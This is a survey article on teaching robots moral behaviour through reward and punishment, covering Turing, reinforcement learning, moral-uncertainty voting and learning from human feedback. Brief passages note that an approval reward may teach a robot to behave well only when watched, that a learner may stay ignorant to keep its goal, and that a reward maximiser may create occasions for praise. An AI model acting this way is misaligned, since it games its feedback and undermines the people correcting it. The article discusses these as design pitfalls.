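# Bottom-up machine ethics: teaching robots moral behaviour through reward and punishment

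## Rules, learning and the basic idea of moral training by reward

Machine ethics is the study of how to give computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. It differs from computer ethics, which is the study of what people do with computers. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, an early manifesto for the field, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) address the engineering problem of how to get machines to act as if they were moral agents, reliably enough that people can trust them outside a controlled workplace. They set aside the question of whether a machine could ever be a genuine moral agent, with free will or a mind. One of their examples is whether a multipurpose robot should hurry to help a stranger when this delays the work its owner gave it.

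Researchers usually divide machine ethics into top-down and bottom-up approaches. Top-down approaches give a machine explicit rules or a moral theory to apply, while bottom-up approaches let it acquire moral behaviour from experience, examples or feedback. The division goes back to *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, which also included hybrids of the two.

The top-down approach is the more obvious one, and its best-known example, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, also illustrates its problems. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, points out that Asimov wrote story after story about laws that conflict with each other or that a robot cannot apply without knowing the exceptions. Real moral theories are not much easier to program. Allen and colleagues observe that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible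 actions, or none, and that some would require a machine to compute consequences endlessly. A designer can settle for a modest list of constraints, but the machine then behaves inoffensively only in the kinds of situation the designer predicted.

Wallach describes a bottom-up approach in which the designer builds an environment where a machine explores courses of action and earns rewards for praiseworthy ones. Like a child, the machine does not begin with a moral theory, and Wallach suggests borrowing from Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologists who described stages in children's moral development. Allen and colleagues think a developmental approach might be the most practicable one. They warn, though, that raising children does not reliably produce moral adults, and they question whether it would work better on robots. Machines have one advantage over children, since engineers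 may be able to copy the software of a single well-educated machine into all the others.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of educating a machine by reward and punishment is much older than machine ethics. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to build a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation. Writing a program for an adult mind seemed like too much work, so Turing proposed writing a simpler program, something like a child's mind, and then educating it.

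Part of the machine's schooling would use punishment and reward signals. The builder must construct the machine so that events shortly before a punishment signal are unlikely to be repeated, while events that led up to a reward signal become more likely. Turing notes that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. He had taught one child machine a few things this way, but he considered the teaching too unorthodox to count as a real success. Turing's proposal dates from 1950, but a timeline in KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* traces education by rewards and punishments to his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which stayed unpublished until 1968.

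Turing was trying to produce intelligence, and the passage doesn't mention right and wrong, so it would be a stretch to call it a proposal for moral training. He also thought that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process", because if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. This limit applies to teaching morals as much as to teaching anything else.

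A yes-or-no signal can at best halve the number of possible behaviours. A robot that chooses between four actions in each of only ten situations has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible ways to behave, so a teacher would need twenty perfectly informative signals to single out one of them. A real home has far more than ten situations. Turing illustrated this limit on teaching by reward and punishment with a child who must discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess.

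Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels. The teacher uses rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, and can then teach it by giving orders. This method would later be called a hybrid, because Turing thought that praise and blame alone would not be enough to train a machine.

### Kaas's case for learning, and the reply

Kaas makes the most sweeping argument for the bottom-up side in *Raising Ethical Machines*. He argues that all top-down approaches are fundamentally limited, and that reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, does not have the same problems. Kaas defines rigidity as an inability to act in situations that nobody explicitly accounted for. He gives the example of a robot that looks after old people or children and could do harm by recharging at the wrong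 moment. Few designers would think to write a moral rule about charging times.

Reinforcement learning avoids rigidity in this sense. It produces a policy, a learned mapping from situations to actions, which always yields some action. Suppose a robot delivering medicine has one rule against entering a child's play area and another requiring it to arrive on time. If the only other route is blocked, the robot can't follow both rules, and they don't determine what it should do, but a trained robot would still take some action.

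The argument is weaker on whether the learner will do something good, since its choice may be close to arbitrary in a situation unlike any in its training. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik list two problems among the main challenges for learning from human feedback. A trained agent's moral behaviour does not carry over to new environments, and the only justification the agent can give for a decision is that it maximised the reward.

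An obvious objection is that someone must still choose the rewards, since a learner discovers only how to earn them, not which behaviour deserves them. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that the moral standing of a trained agent's behaviour has to come from that of at least some of its ingredients, including the reward signals, the available actions and the description of the situation, all of which people select. Wallach (2007), in an article in a Terasem journal, raises the same difficulty about evolving moral machines instead of training them, asking how anyone would specify the survival of the "most moral". Kaas (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Implementing machine ethics*, still holds that reinforcement learning is the best way to raise ethical machines, but concedes that their abilities derive from humans and that they lack the normative commitments humans have.

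The reply leaves the bottom-up approach with a different advantage, which is that it asks people only to judge cases rather than to supply a complete moral code. People can often see that a particular delivery went badly without being able to state the rule it broke, though who should make these judgements is disputed. The drawback is a loss of oversight. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues for rule-based machines partly on the grounds that they behave more predictably and that people can scrutinise their decisions. Turing had already accepted this drawback, remarking that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it.

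### A robot with medicine to deliver

Suppose a home robot has to carry medicine to someone in another room. It earns 10 points for delivering the medicine and loses 1 point for every move. The short route takes 4 moves but crosses an area where a child plays, and a detour around that area takes 6. A walking stick lies on the floor where its owner may need it, and picking it up takes 2 extra moves on either route.

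The state, *s*, is the robot's description of its current situation, for example *s* = (position, medicine delivered or not, stick on the floor or not). An action, *a*, is one of the set *A* of things the robot can do, such as a step in some direction. The policy, π, maps each state to an action, *a* = π(*s*). The reward, *r* = *R*(*s*, *a*), is a number that depends on the state and the action. An ordinary step gives *r* = −1, and the step that completes the delivery gives 10 − 1 = 9.

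The standard theory assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the description of the state must include everything relevant to the robot's choice. The state above leaves out whether the child is there. However carefully people judged its conduct, this robot could not learn to cross the play area when it is empty and avoid it when it is occupied.

A learner does not go for the largest immediate reward. It tries to maximise the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

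*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and the short route is worth −1 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 6. With γ = 0.9 the delivery reward, which comes three steps after the first move, is worth only 0.9³ × 9 = 6.56, and the whole route is worth about 3.85. The detour is worth 4 without discounting and about 1.22 with it. The short route ranks higher in both cases, but discounting increases the penalty for delay, which makes decent actions that take time relatively less attractive.

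The robot does not know these totals at the start. Q-learning, one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, estimates them from experience. It keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action in every state, an estimate of the discounted sum that will follow if the robot takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

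Here *s*′ is the state the robot has reached, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ it could take there. The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the reward just received plus the best estimate for what follows, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one surprise changes the estimate.

Every estimate starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. On its first trip along the short route, the robot loses 1 point for each of the first three moves, and their estimates fall to −0.5. The fourth move earns 9 points, and its estimate rises to 4.5. On the second trip, the third move leads to a state whose best move is now valued at 4.5, so the third move's estimate rises to 1.5. With each trip, the value of the delivery spreads back towards the start. If the robot keeps trying both routes, the estimate for the first step settles at 6 on the short route and 4 on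 the detour. A learner has to choose at random now and then, or it may never find the better course. Turing also thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine.

In a large world, a table of estimates would be too long to be practical, so engineers apply the same logic but train a neural network to produce the estimates.

So far the robot has only a task reward, the reward for getting the job done. These are its options:

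| What the robot does | Moves | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, leaves the stick | 4 | 6 |
| Short route, picks up the stick | 6 | 4 |
| Detour, leaves the stick | 6 | 4 |
| Detour, picks up the stick | 8 | 2 |

The highest-scoring option is the one that most people would like least, and the considerate one scores lowest. The robot has not malfunctioned. It loses 2 points by sparing the child and another 2 by helping with the stick, and gains none for either. Moral training by reward changes these totals by adding a moral reward, which is a reward or punishment for how the robot does the job.

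"Punishment" here means a negative number that the learner receives for what it does. Writers on machine learning sometimes call this negative reinforcement, but in psychology that term means making a behaviour more frequent by taking something unpleasant away. A car that chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt negatively reinforces fastening it. Punishment makes a behaviour less frequent, which is how Turing used the word. If a robot loses 3 points on entering the play area, that is punishment for entering. If it loses a point for every move until it leaves, the end of the losses negatively reinforces leaving. The learning rule treats both as negative numbers, but a robot can learn to leave a place quickly without learning to stay out of it.

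### How much work there is

Machine ethics relied on logic and explicit rules for most of its history and adopted reinforcement learning late. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for publications that combine "reinforcement learning" with a phrase such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" or "value alignment". They narrowed 605 results to 62 relevant papers (the caption of their selection diagram gives 48), all from before 4 January 2024. The yearly count rises from 2020 and peaks in 2023, the last full year they covered.

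These papers put the ethics in the reward more often than in any other part of the learner, and the reward is also where the medicine robot would need it. According to the review, 22 of the 62 papers modify the reward function and eight modify the policy. A common design gives the learner an ethical reward separate from the one for its task. Other researchers treat ethics as a constraint that the learner must not break, or as the welfare of a group of agents.

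Vishwanath and colleagues describe this work as mostly bottom-up, and note that few of the papers set out to train an agent in a particular moral theory. The term "bottom-up" fits some of the papers only loosely. The review lists twelve as deontological, meaning concerned with duties and rules, and this group includes work in which researchers wrote down norms and had the learner optimise for them. A programmer who enters "minus 5 for crossing the play area" has written a rule and set a penalty for breaking it. Reinforcement learning is bottom-up when the rewards and penalties come from experience or from people's judgements of what the robot did.

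The experiments are modest, and most take place in small artificial worlds. Very few teams use the same one. Only one family of tests has become common, in which several agents must share resources fairly, often by foraging on a grid where they can also steal. In other tests, an agent learns to play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts, or to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at others. The rubbish game appears in four papers, all by one team. Some tests have little to do with ethics, such as one in which a robot chef learns which meals its owner likes. The reviewers found only two moderately sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market.

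Because the settings differ so much, researchers have mostly compared their ethical learners with learners without any ethics built in, a weak baseline, and hardly ever with each other's. The 62 papers therefore show that a suitable reward can change an agent's behaviour in a toy world, but they give little reason to prefer one way of choosing that reward over another.

After the review closed, Stenseke argued in a 2025 thesis at Lund University that developers should build moral machines bottom-up, with close attention to the human practices in which the machines will operate. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, addressed the problem of justification with a learner that acquires moral reasons from feedback on individual cases, so that its decisions can be justified by those reasons and not only by its score.

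## Deciding what reward and punishment should stand for

Anyone choosing a moral reward for the medicine robot first has to decide what the reward stands for. A positive reward could mean that the robot did the right thing, that things turned out well, that it showed a good trait such as care, or that someone approved. In easy cases, all four meanings lead to the same judgment. For example, a robot that runs over a toddler's hand has broken a rule, caused harm, acted carelessly and upset the parents.

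The readings differ when the robot crosses the play area and no child is there. Suppose the robot's description of the situation now includes whether a child is present, looking takes no extra move, and the moral penalty is 3 points. Before any penalty, the short route is worth 6 points and the detour 4, so the penalty is enough to make the robot choose the detour.

| What the reward stands for | Moral reward for crossing the empty area | Value of the short route | Best choice |
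|---|---|---|---|
| The act was right (rule: keep out of the play area) | −3 | 3 | Detour |
| The outcome was good | 0, because nobody came to harm | 6 | Short route |
| The robot showed care | 0 if it looked first, −3 if it did not | 6 or 3 | Look, then the short route |
| A person approved | −3 from a nervous parent, 0 if nobody is watching | 3 or 6 | Depends on who is watching |

Each reading has a drawback. Under the rule, the robot goes around the carpet every day, even when no child is there and someone is waiting for medicine. The designer could limit the rule to times when a child is on the carpet, but would then have to predict the exceptions, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

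If reward depends only on outcomes, a robot that drives through a crowd of children and happens to injure no one scores 0. If one such crossing in ten injures a child and an injury loses the robot 30 points, the average score is −3, but a robot that learns only from outcomes has to injure children to learn this. Rewarding care requires a way to tell whether the robot looked, and whether it would have stopped if it had seen a child. Approval is the easiest signal to collect, but it may teach the robot to behave well only when people are watching.

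### Good in degrees, right or wrong outright

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a number can't represent an act's being right. They draw on a contrast from the philosopher Selim Berker, in which good and bad come in degrees and have a neutral point between them, while an act is either right or wrong. Rewards also come in degrees and can be zero, so they are much better suited to representing that an act is good or bad in some respect, or that there is a reason for or against it, than that it is right.

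In their analysis, an act is right, by the standard that the reward expresses, if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward overall. The medicine robot loses a point for every ordinary step, so each one is in that sense slightly bad, but a step towards the patient can still be right.

The penalty of 3 in the table makes crossing only somewhat bad, so the robot will still cross if the alternative is bad enough. If furniture blocked the usual detour and the way round took ten moves, the detour would be worth 0, while the short route would still be worth 3 after the penalty. The robot would then cross to save six moves, and most people mean something stricter than that by "wrong". A designer who wants a real prohibition needs to set an enormous penalty or remove the action from the robot's options.

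Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a single number hides separate moral reasons. They compare smoking a cigarette, which is good because it is pleasant and bad because it harms health, with going for a run, which is bad because it is uncomfortable and good because it improves health. An ordinary reward function can rate an act as good or bad in only one respect. The robot's −3 might combine −4 for danger to a child with +1 for sparing the patient a wait, or it might be −3 for annoyance about tyre marks on the toys. The robot receives the same number either way, and that number would not help it justify its choice.

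One remedy is to use a separate reward for each value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do this, and Knoks and Slavkovik think their method fits moral theory better than most. But the method ranks the values in a fixed order, whereas the importance of a moral reason usually varies with the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation the promise could matter more than someone's welfare.

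Knoks and Slavkovik also hold that a robot's behaviour counts as moral only if the robot has a distinct moral reward. They treat the usual reward as the learner's self-interest, and morality as a separate standard that sometimes conflicts with it. In their view, the Pac-Man player that learned to leave ghosts alone fails this test because the rewards its trainers inferred from demonstrations mix points for playing well with the intended moral penalty.

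The requirement concerns what people may say about the robot more than what the robot does. The robot takes the same route whether the designer subtracts the 3 points inside one combined reward function or adds two separate functions together. Keeping the two functions separate is still useful because it lets the designer see how much moral reward the robot gave up for speed. Knoks and Slavkovik offer their analysis as one consideration in comparing methods and don't think it should be decisive.

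### A standard the robot cannot see

The designer may not know the correct moral standard either. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) assume that there is one true ethical utility function, which gives the moral value of each act in each situation. They treat this function as a fact about the world that the robot cannot observe, like whether there is a child behind the sofa. The robot starts with some beliefs about it, revises them based on what people tell or show it, and chooses the course of action with the highest expected ethical utility. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

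The robot then treats a parent's frown as evidence about the moral reward rather than as the reward itself, and could give the frown less weight if the parent couldn't see that the play area was empty.

Their main illustration, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong, who works on the safety of artificial intelligence. A robot does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it gives the two possibilities even odds. If baking is ethical, baking a cake is worth 1. If killing is ethical, killing three people is worth 3. The wrong choice is worth 0 in either case. The robot can also ask a companion, who knows the answer, and asking is free. The expected values are:

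- Bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- Kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- Ask, then do what the answer favours: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

So the robot asks which standard is correct. In Armstrong's original version, the learner pursues a mixture of the candidate standards, weighted by how likely each currently seems. It can foresee that an answer will change its goal, so it may serve its current goal better by never asking. Abel and colleagues remove this incentive to stay ignorant by keeping the goal fixed, so that new information changes only the robot's estimate of what the goal is.

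In this deliberately silly example, a robot without a companion to ask would kill three people, and it would go on preferring to kill until it was more than 75 per cent sure that baking was the ethical option. It would do so because the example sets no penalty for killing people wrongly. If the penalty were 100, killing at once would be worth −48.5 and the robot would bake. The hidden-standard model specifies how a robot should act on its moral doubts, but not which standards it should consider or how large their rewards should be.

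Asking questions can also reduce a robot's reward. In another problem, Burning Room, someone sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the owner cares more about the object or about the robot, and each question subtracts 0.5 from its reward. If there is a fire, the long, safe route is worth 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. The short route through the flames is worth 6.5 if the owner cares more about the object and −11 if the owner cares more about the robot.

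Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask when there is a fire, but on their own figures this depends on what it already believes. At even odds and without discounting, asking is worth 5.6 on average, slightly less than taking the long route. Asking is the better choice only if the robot is already more than 62.5 per cent sure that the object matters more. A robot that reasons this way will not ask people questions whose answers would hardly change what it does. Abel and colleagues point out that it also would not carry out horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are unethical.

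Knoks and Slavkovik object that the policy in Cake or Death is moral only incidentally. The robot asks because asking maximises expected reward, and they think maximising reward has little to do with whether a policy is morally good. They also find the moral theory very odd, because it implies that killing three people is the best thing to do in one of the two possible worlds.

Calling this odd is fair, but calling it incidental seems too strong. The model's only reward is the ethical one, so a robot that maximises expected reward is doing what it can to act ethically while in doubt. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves count the "true ethical utility function" as a strength, because it gives moral words something to refer to. A more serious weakness is that the model assumes a companion who always knows the answer. Abel and colleagues say that the question put to the companion stands in for the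 real problem of communicating values, and they list as an open problem who should teach the robot and what to do when teachers conflict.

### Rewards written from moral theories

Moral philosophy is the obvious source of candidate standards. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) propose writing moral theories into the reward and letting the machine learn how to behave accordingly. They think this approach, which they call a hybrid, would be easier to inspect than values inferred entirely from human behaviour and more adaptable than fixed rules.

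Their examples use games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. A player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the repeated game, players can also respond to the previous round.

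A utilitarian reward is the sum of the two payoffs. An equality reward is 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum. A kindness reward is a bonus for cooperating, and a deontological reward is a penalty for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round. With 3 points for both the bonus and the penalty, the learner's rewards are as follows:

| Learner, opponent | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Deontological |
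|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperates, defects | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −3 if the opponent cooperated last round, otherwise 0 |
| Defects, defects | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 if the opponent cooperated last round, otherwise 0 |

Writing the theories out like this reveals some oddities. The equality reward is as high when both players betray each other as when both cooperate, because the players end up equal either way. That may be why the equality learner was the least efficient in the experiments that Tennant and colleagues review, although all the moral learners could reach full cooperation given enough time. The kindness reward goes to the learner for cooperating even when the other player exploits it.

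Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, then used such rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model, to play the prisoner's dilemma. They trained it for 1,000 episodes and repeated each experiment five times. The instructions called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not simply recall what people have written about the game. Its main opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's last move.

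The model learned to defect when trained on the game's payoffs. With a deontological penalty of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, it soon avoided doing so nearly 100 per cent of the time. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, which the penalty did not require. The utilitarian reward produced mutual cooperation. A model trained on the game's payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward partly unlearned its selfishness.

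The researchers then tested the models on four other games. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where defection would have produced a larger combined payoff. It had been trained with a utilitarian reward, but it learned to cooperate because cooperating was always best in the one game it had trained on. Its behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two action labels. A reward based on a moral theory can evidently teach a model behaviour that works in the training game but departs from the theory in other games.

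*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are so similar that it is hard to show any general moral learning, and that this kind of training shapes the model's answers but ignores the reasoning behind them. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) addresses the second objection by comparing two groups of models. One group is rewarded for its moves, as in Tennant's work, and the other for its moral reasoning, which another language model scores from 0 to 4. What this second reward stands for therefore depends on the scoring model, whose scores nobody had validated against human moral judgements.

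*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, provides better evidence on generalisation. It reports that training a model with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced its harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, and only when the difficulty of the game suited the model. Training on two-player games of reciprocity, a category that includes the prisoner's dilemma, did not have this effect.

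The utilitarian reward would pose a more practical problem for a home robot. Tennant and colleagues note that it requires the learner to observe or reliably estimate everyone's payoffs, whereas their deontological norm requires the learner only to remember the opponent's last move. The medicine robot can easily tell whether it has entered the play area, but it can't measure how much the patient suffered while waiting. This gives designers a practical reason to prefer rewards for keeping rules, regardless of which moral theory is true, a question on which Tennant and colleagues take no position.

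### Spreading belief over several theories

People who cannot settle on one theory might give some weight to several. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assign each theory a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. The simplest method multiplies each theory's reward by its credence and adds the results:

*R* = *C*₁*W*₁ + *C*₂*W*₂ + …

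Here *C* is the credence in a theory and *W* is the value that the theory gives to the act. Moral theories have no common unit for *W*, which is a problem when combining them. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and the learner can switch it to a track where it will hit one. Under utilitarianism, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. Under a deontological theory that counts only the harm the learner causes, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. With a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism and 0.7 in the deontological theory, the weighted scores are −1 for switching and −1.5 for doing nothing, so the learner switches.

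Multiplying all the deontological values by 10 doesn't change how the theory ranks the options, but switching then scores −7.3 and the learner does nothing. Cake or Death has the same problem, though less obviously, because comparing 1 for a cake with 3 for a killing assumes that two rival moralities share a scale.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units it uses. In Nash voting, each theory gets an equal budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the program scales the votes by credence. A separate learner for each theory casts its votes to get the best result for that theory. In the trolley problem, both learners spend their whole budgets on their preferred option, so the theory with the higher credence wins no matter how many people are on the track. If more decisions with unknown stakes are coming,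 the learners have a reason to save some votes, and the outcome depends somewhat more on the stakes.

Nash voting also misses compromises. In another version of the problem, the learner can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing, switching and doing nothing have utilitarian values of −1, −2 and minus the number of people on the main track, and deontological values of −4, −1 and 0. Nash voting almost never selects switching, which is neither theory's best option but is tolerable under both.

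Variance voting rescales each theory's values by how widely they typically vary, which prevents a theory from gaining influence through exaggerated values. If the trolley problem is treated as a single decision, with ten people on the main track and equal credence in each theory, switching scores about 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing the man −0.27.

The drawback of variance voting is that an option nobody would choose can alter the result. In the case of the five people on the track, with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, variance voting favours switching when the choice is treated as a single decision. Suppose the learner could also press a button that triggers a catastrophe, with a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory. Neither theory favours pressing it, but the button widens the range of utilitarian values so much that the difference between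 one death and five counts for almost nothing, and the learner now does nothing. Similarly, a home robot might change its route because its makers gave it an ability that it will never use.

A better voting rule would not remove every such problem. Kenneth Arrow's theorem implies that any deterministic method that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter dictate the result.

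An objection to the whole approach is that people seem to weigh duties against consequences all the time, which suggests that a common scale exists but is hard to find. Ecoffet and Lehman take this objection seriously and suggest that researchers could try to infer the scale from experts' judgements about what to do under uncertainty.

Another difficulty is that the designer has to choose the credences, either from personal belief or from a survey of the people affected. Ecoffet and Lehman can train a learner under many credences at once, so the designer can adjust them later without retraining. This makes a mistake easier to correct, but it doesn't settle what the credences should be. Their experiments also use tiny grid worlds with hand-written values.

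### Rewarding character

All these rewards apply to acts or their results. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts with the agent's character. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, consider it a natural fit for machine learning, because Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues through practice and that practical wisdom requires experience of particular cases. On this view, programmers cannot give a machine practical wisdom as a list of rules.

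The approach also draws attention to the need to notice when there is a moral decision to make. Dilemmas such as the trolley problem leave this out because they present the decision at the start. Berberich and Diepold give the example of an elderly woman getting on a full bus, where it is harder to notice that she needs a seat than to decide to offer her one. Similarly, the medicine robot has to recognise that the walking stick on the floor matters before a reward for picking it up can have much effect.

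Berberich and Diepold name three sources for a moral reward: other people's reactions, the machine's reflection on what it did, and the example of morally admirable people. They concede that nobody has solved the main problem, which is how to specify Aristotle's goal of *eudaimonia*, a life that goes well as a whole, as a reward signal.

Berberich and Diepold propose having the machine observe admirable people and infer what reward those people seem to be pursuing. But records of historical saints and heroes are few, and describe situations unlike modern ones. Collecting examples from the general public would supply more data, but from people who don't always act well. Berberich and Diepold hope people would behave better than usual if they knew they were being recorded.

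Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, define virtues in a way that engineers could test. A virtue is a stable tendency of the policy, which persists when the incentives, the other agents or the surroundings change. One way to instil it, which other researchers had tried in a simple role-playing game, starts from a template of virtuous behaviour and penalises the learner for departing from it. The learner maximises

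*J* = *E*[*R*] − λ*L*

where *E*[*R*] is the expected task reward, *L* is the average squared difference between the learner's action probabilities and the template's, and λ sets how much the difference matters.

Suppose the template has the medicine robot look before crossing 90 per cent of the time, and looking now loses it 1 point. The best probability of looking is then 0.9 − 1/(2λ), or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1 the robot looks 40 per cent of the time, and with λ = 5 it looks 80 per cent of the time. Changing λ therefore adjusts how strongly the robot is disposed to look, but someone still has to write the template, and Ghasemi and Crowley admit that this gets difficult in complicated settings.

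The most fundamental objection is that good behaviour does not prove good character. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person, whose feelings and reason agree, and a continent one, who does the right thing despite being inclined to do otherwise. Both may perform the same act, so a trainer who rewards that act reinforces continence as well as virtue.

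This would not trouble Berberich and Diepold, who use "moral" only in a functional sense. They are content to call a machine moral if people cannot tell its moral behaviour from a person's. Ghasemi and Crowley have a more useful reply, which is to reverse the incentives or change the partners and see whether the behaviour lasts. If a robot looks before crossing only because looking earns points, and it is still learning, it should stop looking soon after the points stop.

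Such a test can expose a weak disposition, but it can't show that a strong one amounts to virtue, because the template or the penalty may just have made the habit hard to dislodge. Ghasemi and Crowley raise a related doubt about their own programme, asking whether any of these methods can avoid turning all moral guidance back into a single number. They suggest that if none can, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

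## How the learner interprets praise and punishment

After deciding what the moral reward stands for, a designer must decide how the robot uses it. Suppose a parent says "good" when the medicine robot picks up the walking stick, and the software records the word as +5. A learning method can add the 5 to a total that the robot tries to maximise. It can store the 5 as an example of the parent's judgement and use many such examples to predict the next one. Or it can treat the word as a clue to what the parent wants the robot to do. Given the same praise, the choice of method can determine whether the robot is helpful or never delivers the medicine.

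### Praise as a quantity to maximise

The most direct method puts feedback where the reward used to be. If *f* is the feedback for an action, the value of that action is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *f* + max (γ*f*₁ + γ²*f*₂ + …)

Here *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the feedback for later actions, and the maximum is over everything the robot could do from then on. The robot takes the action with the highest value. This kind of learner, called a reward maximiser, treats praise just as it treats the 10 points for a delivery. It will accept a punishment now to get more praise later, and it will create occasions for praise if it can.

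### Praise as data for a reward model

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. An ordinary reward may arrive long after the moves that led to it, so the learner has to work out which moves deserve credit. A person watching the robot has already considered where a move is leading, and responds within moments. Knox and Stone conclude that human feedback directly labels the recent move as good or bad, so the learner does not need to add up future feedback.

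A TAMER learner therefore builds a reward model, *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*), which predicts the trainer's feedback for each action, and chooses

*a* = argmax *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*)

which means the action with the highest prediction. At each step the program checks whether any feedback has arrived. If so, it subtracts the prediction for the last move from the feedback and shifts the model a little to reduce the error. Then it looks at the new situation, predicts the feedback for every available action and takes the most promising one. If each correction removes a fifth of the error, the first praise of 5 for picking up the stick raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and the second raises it to 1.8. The prediction doesn't have to reach 5, because only the order of the predictions affects what the robot does.

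The basic version never acts at random. When the robot does something unwelcome, punishment lowers the prediction for that action below the prediction for another, and the robot tries the other one next. Knox and Stone found that this produced enough exploration in their tasks, but they warn that it may not when the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

Human reactions are slow, so a trainer's response may arrive when the robot is already doing something else. TAMER therefore divides each signal among recent moves, according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. In later experiments, reported in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone assumed a delay of between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds, with all delays in that range equally likely. Suppose the medicine robot began its current move 0.2 seconds before the parent said "good". The parent was responding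 to the current move if the delay was between 0.15 and 0.2 seconds, and to the previous move if it was between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. The first of these ranges is a fifth of the total, so the current move gets a fifth of the praise, or 1 point, and the previous move gets 4.

A parent who reacts more slowly than the designer assumed would still mislead the robot. If the parent says "bad" a second after the robot enters the play area, the robot may link the punishment to the move that took it out again.

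### Praise as evidence of what the trainer wants

A learner can also treat feedback as evidence about a hidden fact, namely the policy that the trainer has in mind. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe such a learner, which starts with a degree of belief in every possible target policy, π\*, and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule:

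*P*(π\* | feedback) ∝ *P*(π\*) × *P*(*f*₁ | *s*₁, *a*₁, π\*) × *P*(*f*₂ | *s*₂, *a*₂, π\*) × …

*P*(π\*) is the belief before any feedback, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are now the signals received so far. Each further factor is the probability that the trainer would respond to that action in that way if π\* were the target. In the version that Ho and colleagues tested, feedback runs from −1 to 1, and the likelihoods are

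*P*(*f* | the action was correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*f*))

*P*(*f* | the action was wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(2*f*))

The robot then adds up its belief in all the policies that recommend a given action, and takes the action with the largest sum.

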